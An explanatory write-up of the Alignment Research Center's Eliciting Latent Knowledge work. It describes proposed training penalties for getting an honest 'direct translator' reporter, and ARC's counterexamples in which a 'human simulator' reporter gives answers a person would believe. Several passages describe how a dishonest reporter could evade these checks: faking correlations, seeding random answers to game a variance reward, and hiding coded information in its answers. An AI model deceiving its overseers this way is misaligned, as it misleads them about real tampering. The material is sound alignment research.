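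Suppose the list has 10,000 entries and the claim about the diamond is equally likely to be in any of them. A reporter that reads a fixed set of k entries finds the claim with probability k / 10,000, so it must read 9,900 entries to find it 99 percent of the time. The predicted footage always appears in the same place, because the procedure that ranks plans must be able to read it. A simulator can therefore work from a small fixed set of entries, while a translator would need nearly the whole list, and a penalty on the number of entries read would favor the simulator. The designer could block the reporter from reading the finished footage, which would rule out this simulator but would not help the translator find the claim. The reporter might also then be unable to answer most questions.

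Direct translation is still possible for such a predictor. A reporter that can translate the predictor's internal language could search the list for claims about the diamond and translate those it finds. Christiano and colleagues hope direct translation is also possible in a related case, a predictor that makes deductions in propositional logic, where a translator would have to understand the meaning of the predictor's sentences. But a search reads different entries on different inputs. ARC concludes that the designer seems to have to let the reporter choose what to read for such predictors, and the tampering robber then defeats the penalty again.

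A trained network may be more orderly than the list of claims. Experiments with sparse probes, which read only a few of a model's activations, give evidence on how often real networks keep a fact in a few fixed places. A language model somewhat resembles the list, because it computes activations for each position in a text, and the position where a fact comes up varies with the wording.

Fixed lists could be useful even if they worked for only a few questions. Christiano and colleagues note that one trustworthy answer might help, because a trainer could then require a general reporter to agree with the narrow one. If the diamond's location were among the orderly facts, a trainer could use a narrow reporter restricted to a fixed list to check the general reporter's answers about it. But it is hard to establish that the narrow reporter reads the diamond's location rather than something that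 coincides with it throughout the training set.

### When the set is random

Random subsets require no theory of where the predictor keeps its facts. A trainer could proceed as follows:

1. For each new reporter, decide by chance which activations it may ever read.
2. Train it on the labelled questions using only those.
3. Discard it if its answers on the training questions remain poor.
4. Keep the rest as an ensemble, and reject a plan if any member reports tampering.

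The hope is that some subsets contain enough information for translation but too little for simulation. A reporter trained on such a subset can do well only by translating, and the trainer doesn't need to know which reporter it is, because step 4 lets one honest reporter overrule all the others. Christiano and colleagues would apply the same rule to reporters trained under different penalties, because they think a reporter that fails on new cases will most likely give the reassuring answer a person would give. They add that the rule breaks down if training rewards any reporter for giving alarming answers or for differing from the others.

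The Alignment Research Center objects that a simulator may depend on far fewer activations than a translator. In that case, with high probability, every subset that allows translation also allows simulation, so dropping activations does not help the trainer favor the translator.

The following figures are invented, and serve only to illustrate the objection. Each activation stays in the subset with probability 0.5. Translation needs 10 particular activations, so the chance that a subset allows it is

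0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024 ≈ 0.1%

Simulation needs any one of 40 separate groups of three activations, none of which overlaps with another or with the translator's ten. A given group survives complete with probability 0.5³ = 1/8. All 40 fail to survive with probability

(7/8)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.5%

so simulation remains possible in about 99.5 percent of subsets. A subset that allows translation and rules out simulation has a probability of about 0.1% × 0.5%, or one in 214,000. Of the subsets that allow translation, only one in about 209 excludes the simulator.

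The failure occurs because what the simulator needs is redundant. The translator's ten activations are the same in every row of this table, and only the number of groups that would suffice for simulation varies.

| Groups of three that each allow simulation | Chance that at least one survives | Subsets per one that allows only translation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | about 1,170 |
| 5 | 48.7% | about 2,000 |
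| 40 | 99.5% | about 214,000 |
| 100 | 99.9998% | about 645 million |

With a single group, most subsets that allow translation exclude simulation, and the method needs an ensemble of a few thousand reporters. If simulation needed all 120 activations in the 40 groups, practically every subset that allowed translation would exclude it. So random subsets work well if predicting a person's belief takes all of the footage in detail. But neighboring pixels and successive frames show the same diamond, and a person needs only a few of them to conclude that it is there.

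Redundancy in the information needed for translation would help the translator. If 40 separate sets of ten activations each allowed translation, the chance that at least one set survived would be about 3.8 percent, and about one subset in 5,400 would allow only translation. A predictor may well hold several copies of the fact that the diamond is gone. Nobody knows in advance whether it holds more copies of that fact or of what the camera shows.

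Changing the share of activations that a reporter keeps makes little difference. With the original figures, if each activation is kept with probability q, the chance that a subset allows only translation is q¹⁰ × (1 − q³)⁴⁰. This chance is highest at q ≈ 0.43, where only about one subset in 127,000 qualifies. If q is lower, at least one of the translator's ten activations is missing too often, and if q is higher, some group of three nearly always survives.

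Very large ensembles also make step 4 hard to use. Suppose that each reporter, because its information is incomplete, wrongly reports tampering on one safe plan in 100,000, and that these mistakes are independent. With 214,000 reporters, at least one would raise a false alarm on about 88 percent of safe plans. The owner would reject most safe plans or start to ignore lone alarms, even though the single honest reporter's warning would also be a lone alarm. Step 3 removes the reporters with the worst information, but it can't reduce the error rate below what the training set is large enough to measure.

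A trainer could drop activations in a more deliberate pattern. If someone knew which 120 activations the simulator uses, a single coin flip could drop them all, and about one subset in 2,000 would allow translation but not simulation. But finding those activations requires a way to recognize what reveals the person's belief, and a reconstructor trained to do this would again fail on sets that reveal the belief but little of the footage. ARC expects correlated or cleverer patterns to be quantitatively stronger than plain random dropping but still open to the same counterexamples.

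### Compressing the predictor's state

In all of these proposals the reporter receives some of the predictor's own activations. Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and an anonymous entrant known as "P", who shared in the first-round prizes with $10,000, proposed to give it something new instead. Another model, the compressor, reads the predictor's whole state and writes a shorter one, and the reporter sees only that. The Alignment Research Center describes a version with these parts:

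1. Choose a large set S of questions.
2. Train the compressor to turn the predictor's state into a code Z from which a reporter can answer the questions in S.
3. Penalize either the size of Z or the success of another model that tries to reconstruct the footage from Z.
4. Let the reporter answer from Z alone.

With a penalty on size, the loss has the form

total loss = answer loss on S + λ × size of Z

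The compressor reads all of the predictor's activations, so it could handle the predictor that keeps a list of claims. It could find the claim about the diamond wherever it is and write it in a fixed position in Z. The reporter then can't vary what it reads, so it can't take a shortcut on only some inputs. Without the footage, it also couldn't determine for certain what a person saw. A simulator would have to guess the person's belief from facts about the diamond, and the simplest way to score well might be to report those facts.

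*ELK contest submission*, by Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, requires the model to make its predictions from what the reporter says. They assume that direct translation preserves everything human concepts can express, so a reporter that simulated a person would lose more of the model's knowledge and make the predictions worse. This bottleneck therefore rewards the reporter for passing on information that helps to predict the footage, while the compression proposals penalize Z for containing it.

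ARC's counterexample to compression places the human simulation inside the compressor. The steps would be:

1. Extract the predicted footage from the predictor's state.
2. Work out what a person who saw it would believe, as a probability for each possible world.
3. Group together all worlds that give the same answers to the questions in S, and add up their probabilities.
4. Write the result in the shortest possible code.

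Everything in this code follows from the answers to S, so a reconstructor can recover very little of the footage from it. The answers score as well in training as honest ones, and they repeat every mistake the person would make.

The code is also very short. Suppose, as a simplified example, that S has three yes-or-no questions, on whether the diamond is on its pedestal, whether the door is closed and whether anyone is in the room, and that the person is sure of all three answers. In an optimal code, a set of answers that occurs with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. If 90 percent of training cases have the diamond in place, the door closed and nobody in the room, that combination takes 0.15 bits. If three other combinations make up 5, 3 and 2 percent of cases, the average is about 0.62 bits per case. If Z instead contained the predictor's own variables, so that the reporter could translate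 them, a single position recorded to 32 bits would take about 50 times as much space. ARC calls the code based on human simulation substantially better than any that would help with direct translation, because it discards everything about the predictor's state that means nothing to a person.

This comparison leaves out one honest alternative, in which the compressor translates directly and writes down the true answers. On the training set the true answers are the same as the person's, so this code would also average 0.62 bits, and the size of Z gives no reason to prefer one compressor to the other. The choice between translation and simulation has moved from the reporter into the compressor, and the training data still can't settle it, for the same reason as before.

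The penalty on size favors simulating the person on questions that people cannot answer. Suppose S includes the question of whether somebody is hiding in a ventilation shaft that no camera covers. Nobody grades the answer, so a wrong one is not penalized in training. Recording the truth would take up to one bit per case. The person's belief about the shaft hardly varies with the footage, so a compressor that simulates her needs almost no space for it. Compression therefore tends to remove the facts that the owner would most need a reporter for.

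A larger set S might make simulation harder, because the compressor would have to work out the person's view on many more matters and keep the answers consistent. But it would also reveal more of the footage. If S includes questions about the lighting, the position of each object and the time on the wall clock, the answers almost describe the picture, and the penalty for successful reconstruction starts to apply to the honest compressor too. S therefore has to exclude questions that only someone who had seen the footage could answer but keep questions about the causes behind it, and the two kinds are often closely connected.

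ARC is unsure whether the counterexample is computationally feasible, and grants that compression does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder. The simplest way to find the person's distribution over answers is to list every possible world. If the person's model had only 50 yes-or-no variables, there would be 2⁵⁰ worlds, about 10¹⁵, and a computer that checked a billion per second would take 13 days for one training example. A realistic human model is much larger. An actual compressor would have to approximate the optimal code, and direct translation might be the best approximation available, because the predictor has already done its own inference and the compressor could use the result.

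In some settings, there are tricks that approximate the optimal code with little computation. ARC considers the availability of such tricks a pessimistic assumption about the world, beyond those its simpler counterexamples need. The proposal still fails under the rules of ARC's game. In practice, ARC expects the best compressor to do something like direct translation in some places and something more like human imitation in others. A reporter that reads such a compressor's output cannot distinguish the answers that came from translation from those that came from imitation.

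## Penalties for answers that change abruptly

The penalties on late reading and on reading many activations fail because a reporter that chooses what to read can often find a shortcut to the person's belief. Sam Marks, another entrant in the contest, proposed comparing the reporter's answers about two slightly different situations. A small change in the world usually changes facts such as the diamond's position only slightly. But it can reverse a person's belief, because it can determine whether she notices a theft.

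### The screen that goes up between two frames

The Alignment Research Center explains the proposal with a series of hypothetical robberies. In each one, a robber puts a screen in front of the camera, plays a film on it of the room with the diamond in place, and steals the diamond. If the screen goes up slowly, the camera records it going up, but if it goes up entirely between two frames, a person watching the footage notices nothing.

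The screen takes 1 second to go up in the first robbery, 0.5 seconds in the second, 0.25 seconds in the third, and so on. ARC supposes that the tenth robbery is the first in which the screen goes up fast enough to escape the camera, so the camera must take between 256 and 512 frames per second. At an ordinary 30 frames per second, the sixth robbery could escape it.

| Robbery | Time to raise the screen | Direct translator: is the diamond in the room? | Human simulator: is the diamond in the room? |
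|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 s | "no" | "no" |
| 2 | 0.5 s | "no" | "no" |
| 9 | 0.0039 s | "no" | "no" |
| 10 | 0.0020 s | "no" | "yes" |

The ninth and tenth robberies differ by only two thousandths of a second, and the direct translator answers questions about them in almost the same way. The human simulator, however, reports a theft in each of the first nine robberies and a safe diamond in the tenth.

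### Why the simulator's answers jump

In the person's model, each state of the world produces certain footage, and small changes in the state produce small changes in the footage. A human simulator does the reverse, inferring from footage a state that would explain it. ARC points out that the inverse of a continuous function can be discontinuous.

A simple example is wrapping a line around a circle. Take a number x from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and place it on the circle at

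f(x) = (cos 2πx, sin 2πx)

A small change in x moves the point a small distance. However, x = 0.01 and x = 0.99, which are at opposite ends of the line, are close together on the circle. When the point moves a short distance across the place where the ends meet, the inferred x jumps from 0.99 to 0.01.

In the vault, x = 0 could stand for an untouched room, and values approaching 1 for thefts with faster and faster screens. As x approaches 1, the footage looks more like footage of the untouched room, although the diamond is gone in every theft. At some point the person switches explanations, and her belief about the diamond's location jumps from the robber's pack to the pedestal. The direct translator starts from the predictor's latent state, which already includes the theft, so it doesn't have to infer what happened from the footage.

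### The penalty and its measure of distance

To turn this into a loss, the trainer needs to say what it means for the world to change only a little, which ARC calls the core challenge. The most straightforward choice is to compare the predictor's activations and treat two worlds as similar if the activations are close. ARC describes the resulting penalty in words. One way to write it is

penalty = average of |R(q, z) − R(q, z′)| / d(z, z′), over pairs with d(z, z′) < δ

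where z and z′ are two latent states, R(q, z) is the reporter's answer to question q when it reads z, d is a distance such as the ordinary Euclidean one, and δ is the limit below which two states count as close.

The question q must have an answer that people expect to vary smoothly with the state of the world, such as an object's position or orientation. A yes-or-no question would not work well, because even an honest answer to "Is the diamond in the room?" has to flip when someone carries the diamond through the door.

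To apply the penalty, the trainer would

1. run the predictor on many inputs and record its latent states;
2. pick pairs of inputs whose latent states are close;
3. have the reporter answer the same question about both members of each pair;
4. divide the difference between the answers by the distance between the states, and average over the pairs;
5. multiply the average by λ and add it to the answer loss.

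Computing the penalty doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so the pairs can include unlabeled situations. The two reporters agree on every labeled example, so they would get the same penalty on pairs taken only from the labeled data. The penalty can separate them only if some pairs include a situation that people would misjudge, such as the tenth robbery.

Suppose that the diamond is 500 meters from its pedestal after each robbery, and that the latent states of the ninth and tenth robberies are 0.002 apart. When asked how far the diamond is from the pedestal, the translator answers 500 both times and incurs no penalty for this pair. The simulator answers 500 and then 0, so the change in its answer divided by the distance between the latent states is 500 / 0.002 = 250,000. For two robberies on either side of the threshold, halving the distance between their latent states doubles this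 quotient. The largest quotient over all pairs is the Lipschitz constant, which is infinite for a function that jumps. Reporters built from neural networks usually compute continuous functions, so in practice the penalty would measure how steeply the answers change.

All of this assumes that the distance between activations tracks how much the world has changed.

### One inserted word

The predictor in ARC's counterexample describes the world in sentences. If the diamond is gone, it inserts the word "not" into "the diamond is on the pedestal", and almost nothing else in the latent state changes. The translator must reverse its answer in response to this tiny change, so it receives a large penalty. If the footage looks the same in both cases, the simulator gives the same answer and receives no penalty.

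The same problem can arise with network activations instead of sentences. Suppose a network has 10,000 activations, and two unrelated situations typically differ by 1 in each. The Euclidean distance between them is then √10,000 = 100. If a single activation records whether the diamond has been stolen, reversing that fact moves the state by only 1, or 1 percent of the typical distance.

Where the footage reveals the facts, the two reporters give the same answers and get the same penalty. The simulator's penalty is larger when a person's belief jumps while the facts barely change, as between the ninth and tenth robberies, and the translator's is larger when a hidden fact reverses while the activations and the footage barely change. Which reporter has the lower total penalty therefore depends on how the predictor encodes facts and which pairs the trainer picks. For a predictor that stores sentences,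 ARC judges that direct translation is highly discontinuous and that a human simulator can easily be smoother.

### Asking for a smoother predictor

One possible fix is to train the predictor to represent the world more smoothly, for example by requiring that the footage be a continuous function of the latent state or that the latent state change continuously over time. ARC is not sure that such a representation exists in general. Its more direct objection is that the properties used to enforce smoothness can themselves depend abruptly on the underlying state.

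In ARC's example, a continuous change in a ball's momentum abruptly changes where the ball is a few seconds later. This could happen if the ball were rolling toward a hill 1 meter high. Ignoring friction and spin, it needs a speed of √(2 × 9.81 × 1) ≈ 4.43 meters per second to get over, so it rolls back at 4.42 and crosses at 4.44. A predictor that stores momentum in the usual way gives these two balls almost the same latent state, but the correct answers about where they end up are very different. Honest answers about an object's position are therefore penalized, even though people expect such answers to change smoothly. If no camera can see the hill, a human simulator gives the same guess for both balls and avoids the penalty.

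A rule that close latent states must lead to similar footage would also penalize this predictor when the camera can see the ball, even though nothing is wrong with how it stores momentum. Training might then move the two states far apart, which could make the predictor worse. Christiano and colleagues want a solution in which the predictor runs about as fast and predicts about as well as one trained without regard to honesty.

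Another option is to keep the predictor and learn a better measure of distance. This idea is older than the contest. ARC cites an early version, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute survey *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), as a similar intuition. As Christiano and colleagues summarize it, the suggestion is to learn a distance metric over possible worlds under which worlds change slowly over time and nearby worlds behave similarly for all inputs.

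Such a metric could handle the ball example. If each world moves at most c units per second and two worlds are D units apart after t seconds, they must have started at least D − 2ct apart. When c is small, the two rolling balls must therefore start far apart under the metric, so the translator receives little penalty for giving different answers about them.

But the same reasoning can let the simulator escape the penalty. After the ninth robbery, the owner sees the screen going up and calls the police, but after the tenth she does nothing. These two worlds also soon diverge, so the metric may have to place them far apart too, and the simulator's reversal would no longer count as a large change between close worlds. Christiano and colleagues sympathize with the intuition but could not turn it into a promising approach. As of 2022, ARC had not seen or found a definition of continuity that avoided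 these problems, or even one under which the direct translator was smoother than the human simulator.

### Rewarding answers that vary

Other contest entrants proposed nearly the opposite, a reward for answers that vary. A human simulator's answers vary less than a direct translator's, because it gives the same answers whether the diamond is safe or a hacked camera hides its theft. The trainer could therefore reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict or sensitive to changes in the predictor's latent state.

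The counterexample is a reporter that uses the latent state as a random seed, a number that determines a computer's random-looking choices. It infers what a person would believe from the footage, uses the seed to pick one possible world according to those beliefs, and answers as if that world were real. If a person would put the chance of hidden tampering at 3 percent, the reporter describes tampering in about 3 percent of similar-looking cases. The details of the latent state determine which cases, and these may not be the ones where tampering occurred.

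This reporter can collect a larger reward than an honest one. Suppose tampering occurs in 1 percent of these cases. Measured by entropy, the standard measure of unpredictability, the reward is about 0.08 bits for each honest answer and about 0.19 for each random one. The labeled questions do little to stop this, because people label only the cases they are confident about. If a person is 99.9 percent sure, an answer drawn from her beliefs disagrees with her label only once in a thousand cases.

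ARC notes that whenever human simulation is much simpler and faster than direct translation, so is human simulation with a random seed. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so it gave the best proposals of this kind honorable mentions instead of prizes. Rewarding answers for being useful to another model also fails, because a reporter can hide coded information in its answers.

A reporter could satisfy both the reward and the continuity penalty by basing its answers on some activation that varies slowly, and changing an answer only when that activation has moved a long way. Its answers would then vary across situations but be smooth between close ones. The continuity penalty would still count against a reporter that chose its answers by scrambling the latent state, since those answers would reverse at the slightest change.

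### Comparing answers across inputs

The continuity penalty needs a formula that defines which situations are similar. Christiano and colleagues discuss a more flexible approach in which people look for suspicious patterns in the reporter's answers to many inputs. A person might notice two worlds with nearly identical actions and footage where tampering is obvious in only one. If the reporter describes tampering only in that one, it is probably reporting what people can detect.

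A human simulator handles each input separately and gives the answer a person would find most convincing, so its answers may not be consistent across inputs. If the trainer picks sets of inputs at random, a dishonest reporter has no information about which other inputs its answers must agree with, and there are exponentially many possibilities. Answering honestly might then take less computation than producing false answers that are consistent across all of them.

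Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in the theory of computation, in which a weak checker questions powerful machines called provers. A single prover can work out the most convincing answer using an amount of memory that grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem, so the checker cannot trust it on any claim that is too hard to verify with that much memory. Two provers that cannot communicate have a much harder time deceiving the checker. Neither knows what the checker has asked the other, and finding a false story that fits every possible pair of questions generally takes more than exponential time. A reporter that sees only one input at a time is in a similar position. The comparison suggests that the approach could work, but it does not show which checks a trainer should apply to statements about diamonds and cameras.

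The general procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a quantity that people can describe in words, and list its possible values.
2. Sample many inputs and run the predictor forward on each.
3. Have the reporter say which value best describes the quantity in each case.
4. Count how often each value comes up.
5. Have a person rate how implausible these frequencies are, and use the rating as the penalty.

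The penalty uses only frequencies, so the trainer does not need to know the true answer for any input. It is hard to decide which frequencies are implausible, however. A person could compare them with her own expectations, such as that a block on a table will almost always be in the same place a moment later. But where she misunderstands something, an honest reporter will contradict her expectations and incur the penalty. A good check has to detect simulation even when her expectations are wrong.

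### A correlation that gives the simulator away

Christiano and colleagues describe one such check. A robber intends to steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him. Over some set of inputs, the vault stops him 1 percent of the time and tampers with the sensors 1 percent of the time, so the diamond looks safe in about 2 percent of cases. (For random actions, 1 percent would be unrealistically high.)

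Some of the action sequences have a harmless-looking property X, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory, which can corrupt nearby memory and eventually the camera's data. The predictor therefore assigns a 49 percent chance of tampering when X is present. A person can notice X, perhaps with a lot of work, but still puts the chance of tampering at 1 percent. Given X, the predictor's probability that the diamond will look safe is therefore about 50 percent, while the person's is 2 percent. By comparing these figures, she can tell that X helps either the tampering or the defense, but not which.

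The direct translator reports the predictor's probabilities, which are 49 percent for tampering, 1 percent for the diamond being safe, and about 0.5 percent for both, since 0.49 × 0.01 ≈ 0.005.

The human simulator starts from the forecast footage, in which the diamond looks safe in half of the cases with X. In those cases, the person considers tampering and a successful defense equally likely explanations. If the simulator answers in proportion to her beliefs, it reports tampering in 25% of all cases with X (50% × 50%) and a safe diamond in another 25%. It almost never reports both, because once one explanation accounts for the footage, she has no reason to assume the other.

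| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% | 6% |

The simulator's 0.5 percent appears to be a small error in the published example. It is the chance of both events given that the diamond looks safe, or 0.01 × 0.01 / 0.0199. Over all cases with X, the chance should be half that, about 0.25 percent. Both figures are far below the 6 percent expected if the two events were unrelated. With the corrected figures, the correlation is about −0.32 for the simulator and 0 for the translator.

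The size of the effect depends on how far the person's expectations are from the predictor's. Let a and b be her probabilities for tampering and for a successful defense given X, and assume that she considers them independent and that either one makes the diamond look safe. Let r be the predictor's probability that the diamond looks safe divided by hers. The simulator then reports

tampering: r × a

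diamond safe: r × b

both: r × a × b

If the reports were independent, both would occur with probability r² × a × b. The simulator therefore reports both events together 1/r times as often as independence would imply, where r is about 25. The correlation would disappear if she expected the diamond to look safe as often as the predictor does (r = 1), and it would be positive if she expected this more often (r < 1).

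To apply the check, the trainer counts the 16 combinations of four yes-or-no properties: X, tampering, the diamond being safe, and the diamond looking safe. The trainer compares how often the diamond looks safe given X with the person's estimate to determine whether a simulator would produce a negative or a positive correlation, and penalizes that correlation.

About 100 cases with X would be enough to see the difference in this example. If the simulator's reports of tampering and of a safe diamond were independent, the chance that none of the 100 cases had both would be only 0.15 percent. But if X occurred in one input in 10,000, the trainer would need about a million runs of the predictor to find 100 cases, so an efficient version needs a way to sample inputs that have X.

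The check also penalizes the translator if the real events are correlated. For example, the vault might have resources for only one of tampering and defense. The translator's honest reports would then have a correlation of about −0.10, and the simulator's would have one of about −0.33 if the person knew of the limit. Christiano and colleagues argue that the simulator's correlation will always be more negative than the translator's when the diamond looks safe more often than the person expects.

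### How a bad reporter can fake the correlations

A dishonest reporter could start from human simulation and correct its answers. Christiano and colleagues sketch these steps:

1. Use the human simulator to get a probability distribution over the variables in the person's model.
2. Search for sets of three properties X, Y and Z such that X is true of the current input and simulation would make Y and Z strongly correlated, positively or negatively.
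3. Adjust the distribution to push the correlation in the opposite direction, without changing what it implies about the footage.
4. Repeat for enough sets to reduce the penalty by more than the adjustments cost in other ways.

In the example, the reporter could report more often that the vault both tampered with the sensors and protected the diamond. Under plain simulation, it reports both in about 0.5 percent of the cases with X in which the diamond looks safe. If it raises that share to about 17 percent, it reports tampering in 29 percent of all cases with X, a safe diamond in 29 percent, and both in 8.6 percent. The two reported events are then exactly uncorrelated, and the diamond still looks safe half the time.

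Many other false answers would pass too. If T and S are the reported chances of tampering and of a safe diamond, the reports are uncorrelated and fit the footage whenever

(1 − T) × (1 − S) = 0.5

The translator's answers meet this condition, apart from rounding. So do the reversed answers, which put tampering at 1 percent and a safe diamond at about 49.5 percent. The reversed answers would suggest to the owner that repeatedly reading the same memory location protects the diamond. The correlation test rejects plain simulation, but she can't use it to determine which of these accounts is true.

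Christiano and colleagues suspect that some cheating strategy exists for any set of consistency checks. Otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth, whereas people choosing between consistent stories usually also need a preference for simple explanations that have worked before.

Cheating might still take more computation than honesty. Most of the computation in the four steps depends on the person's model, so it becomes negligible if the predictor is large enough. The exception is finding out in which direction the person is wrong about the footage given X. The obvious way is to run the predictor on several inputs with X and compare the results with her expectations. Each run takes as long as the predictor's forecast, so cheating could be slower than translating.

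The reporter can avoid most of this computation if a model of intermediate size exists. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the person's model has size N, the intermediate model 2N, and the predictor 10¹² × N. If running time is proportional to size, a million runs of the intermediate model take about 0.0002 percent as long as one run of the predictor. Errors the intermediate model finds in the person's beliefs are probably real, so the reporter can usually use it to learn which way the person errs. This method fails for clues whose effects only the full predictor can work out, and a trainer who could find such clues would have a much stronger check. But a reporter could also learn during training which way people err about common clues and store the answers in its parameters.

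The cheating reporter can appear more consistent than the honest one, because it can add correlations opposite to those the check penalizes, while the honest reporter translates whatever correlations the predictor has found. A consistency penalty should be lowest for the honest reporter, but this is hard to arrange when the person's own model contains systematic errors. Christiano and colleagues say they have very little idea whether this rules out approaches based on consistency. They call their argument against such checks far from conclusive, and think some check may still give honesty a large advantage in computing time. If they had to protect a powerful system at short notice, they would use the strongest checks they could find. Without a general method, they would have highly skilled people design checks for each case.

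## Penalties for working with many different predictors

The penalties on late reading, on the number of activations read and on abrupt answers all depend on how the reporter uses a single fixed predictor. Christiano and colleagues also consider connecting one reporter to many different predictors and checking whether its answers still make sense. They compare the direct translator to a dictionary. The translator might check for a diamond in the room by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which works only if those variables have the meanings the translator relies on. Another predictor could make the same forecasts with its variables in a different order, and the translator's answers about it would be gibberish. The translator depends on such details for every concept, so a great many changes to the predictor would break it.

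The human simulator needs only the actions and the parts of the predictor that represent the footage. If someone rearranged everything else, it would still give answers that a person finds sensible. It therefore works with far more predictors than the translator does, which suggests the penalty

penalty = log(number of predictors the reporter works with)

alongside a penalty on complexity or computing time. A reporter "works with" a predictor here if its answers look plausible to a person who sees that predictor's forecasts. They don't have to be true.

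Suppose, for illustration, that each possible predictor has a description 1,000 bits long, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. A translator that gives plausible answers for one in 2⁹⁰⁰ of these works with 2¹⁰⁰ predictors, so the logarithm to base 2 is 100. A simulator that gives plausible answers for one in 2⁶⁰ works with 2⁹⁴⁰, so the logarithm is 940.

### What a translator reveals about its predictor

Christiano and colleagues derive the penalty from the main objection to penalizing complexity, which is that translating from a large predictor can take more parameters than simulating a person. But the translator's parameters also carry information about the predictor. Someone who knows how people think about diamonds, doors and robbers would learn a lot about how the predictor works by learning how each of these concepts corresponds to its variables. The translator's parameters could therefore do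 "double duty", defining the reporter and helping to describe the predictor. The predictor and the translator together might then take hardly more parameters than the predictor alone, and perhaps fewer than the predictor and the simulator together.

The simulator's parameters reveal much less, because they describe how a person interprets footage and leave the predictor's other variables almost unconstrained.

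### The scheme with two answering heads

Christiano had developed this idea earlier in 2021 in a series of posts. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (Christiano, 2021) contrasts early versions of the direct translator and the human simulator. *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (Christiano, 2021) looks for a way to make honest answering save as much complexity as it adds.

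In these posts the simulator reuses the predictor's model of people, so it only has to look up what they would answer. Christiano supposes that the world model takes about a trillion bits, the translator adds 10,000 and the simulator adds only 1,000. A simple preference for short descriptions would then favor the simulator by 9,000 bits.

His remedy is to train a model that has both reporters as output heads, and to fill in its parameters in two stages:

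1. Specify both heads and about half of the world model, leaving out everything about how people answer questions. This takes N/2 + 11,000 bits.
2. Fill in the rest of the world model, including the people, on the condition that the two heads agree on the training questions.

Without the condition, the total would be N + 11,000 bits. But almost every way of filling in the people makes them use language wrongly, so their answers differ from the translator's. If only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible people uses language correctly, the condition reduces the total by 10,000 bits, to N + 1,000. The simulator alone has the same description length, so honest answering is no longer at a disadvantage.

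The saving depends on how rarely a random person uses language correctly. If one in 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ did, the condition would save only 4,000 bits, and the total would be N + 7,000. Christiano accepts that the argument fails when a randomly chosen world is more likely to produce correct language than a randomly chosen head. He also suspects that the saving has a hard limit, because training can always make the heads agree by copying one into the other. The scheme could then save at most the bits used for the translator, so the two reporters would at best be equally simple, with no advantage for the honest one.

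To break the tie, Christiano adds a second way of labelling data. One person's quick answers are used to train the heads to agree, while a more careful process, with more recordings and AI assistance, also labels some cases that the quick answers get wrong. If a model of the careful process takes 2,000 bits and a model of the quick answers takes 1,000, the pair made up of the translator and the model of quick answers takes N + 1,000 bits. The pairs that imitate the careful process take at least N + 2,000. Christiano calls the assumptions behind this comparison somewhat heroic.

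This reduction in description length is less likely when the person and the predictor describe the world in different terms. In *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches* (Christiano, 2021), the translator also has to specify a correspondence between the two descriptions, and the simulator has to specify the person's model of the world. The correspondence and the predictor together largely determine the person's model, so in principle specifying the correspondence could shorten the rest of the description by at least as much as it adds. But people may have arrived at their model by looking for a simple one that predicts well, so it may already have a short description. There is no apparent reason to expect a randomly chosen correspondence to lead to such a simple model. Christiano concludes that the simulator could easily have the shorter total description, though he isn't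 confident of it.

ARC's report concentrates on a reporter that simulates the person using its own model of them, whether or not the predictor models people. Christiano and colleagues regard this as the harder case, because stopping the reporter from reusing the predictor's knowledge of people would still leave it free to model them itself.

### Searching for a cheaper predictor

Nobody can count all the predictors that a reporter works with, so the algorithm in the ARC report estimates the number from how many bits it takes to pick one out. That takes about 900 bits if the reporter works with one predictor in 2⁹⁰⁰, but only about 60 if it works with one in 2⁶⁰. This method treats the simplest matching predictor as if it accounted for nearly all of the total. Christiano conjectured that the resulting error is at most a constant factor.

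For a candidate predictor θ, define

L(θ) = inconsistency of θ with the reporter + size of θ

The trainer measures the size by the sum of the squared parameters. To measure the inconsistency, the trainer draws some earlier footage and a sequence of actions and lets the candidate imagine what happens next. A person asks a question about the imagined footage, the reporter answers from the candidate's latent state, and the person grades the answer. The penalty then takes three steps:

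1. Start from the real predictor and use gradient descent to look for an alternative with the lowest L.
2. Subtract the alternative's L from the real predictor's L.
3. Add the size of the reporter.

As a formula,

penalty = L(real predictor) − L(alternative) + size of reporter

The first two terms penalize any complexity the real predictor has beyond what agreement with the reporter requires. If the reporter's answers make sense only when the predictor has a detailed model of locks and thieves, then any consistent alternative needs such a model too, and the penalty for it disappears. The real predictor's size is the same for every reporter, so the choice between two reporters that are both consistent with it depends only on each one's size minus the L of its alternative.

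Running a complete search at every training step would take far too much computation. Christiano and colleagues suggest training the alternative alongside the real predictor and keeping it from one step to the next. Christiano had proposed the same for the two-head scheme, because the best alternative should change slowly as the rest of the model changes. He compares this to generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other and take turns updating.

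The search also has to be hard to sabotage, because a reporter can lower its penalty by making the search fail. The search starts at the real predictor, so if it finds nothing better, L(alternative) equals L(real predictor) and the first two terms cancel. For example, a reporter could give worse answers after any small change to the predictor, but good answers for very different and much smaller predictors. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it would stay at the real predictor and never reach the smaller ones.

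Christiano and colleagues think a real algorithm would have to work more locally. Gradient descent builds the predictor in many small updates, and the trainer could measure how much the reporter's answers help explain each update, instead of compressing the finished predictor. They give no such algorithm.

### Dull worlds that pass the check

Checking single answers about imagined footage isn't enough, because the simplest candidate predictor that passes is one that is certain nothing interesting will ever happen. It forecasts the same quiet room every time, so a reporter needs only a few stock answers to be consistent with it. Suppose this candidate takes 5 bits, the real predictor 1,000, the translator 300 and the simulator 100. The translator's penalty is then 1,000 − 5 + 300 = 1,295, and the simulator's is 1,000 − 5 + 100 = 1,095. The candidate is the same for both, so the penalties differ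 only by the reporters' own sizes, which favors the simulator.

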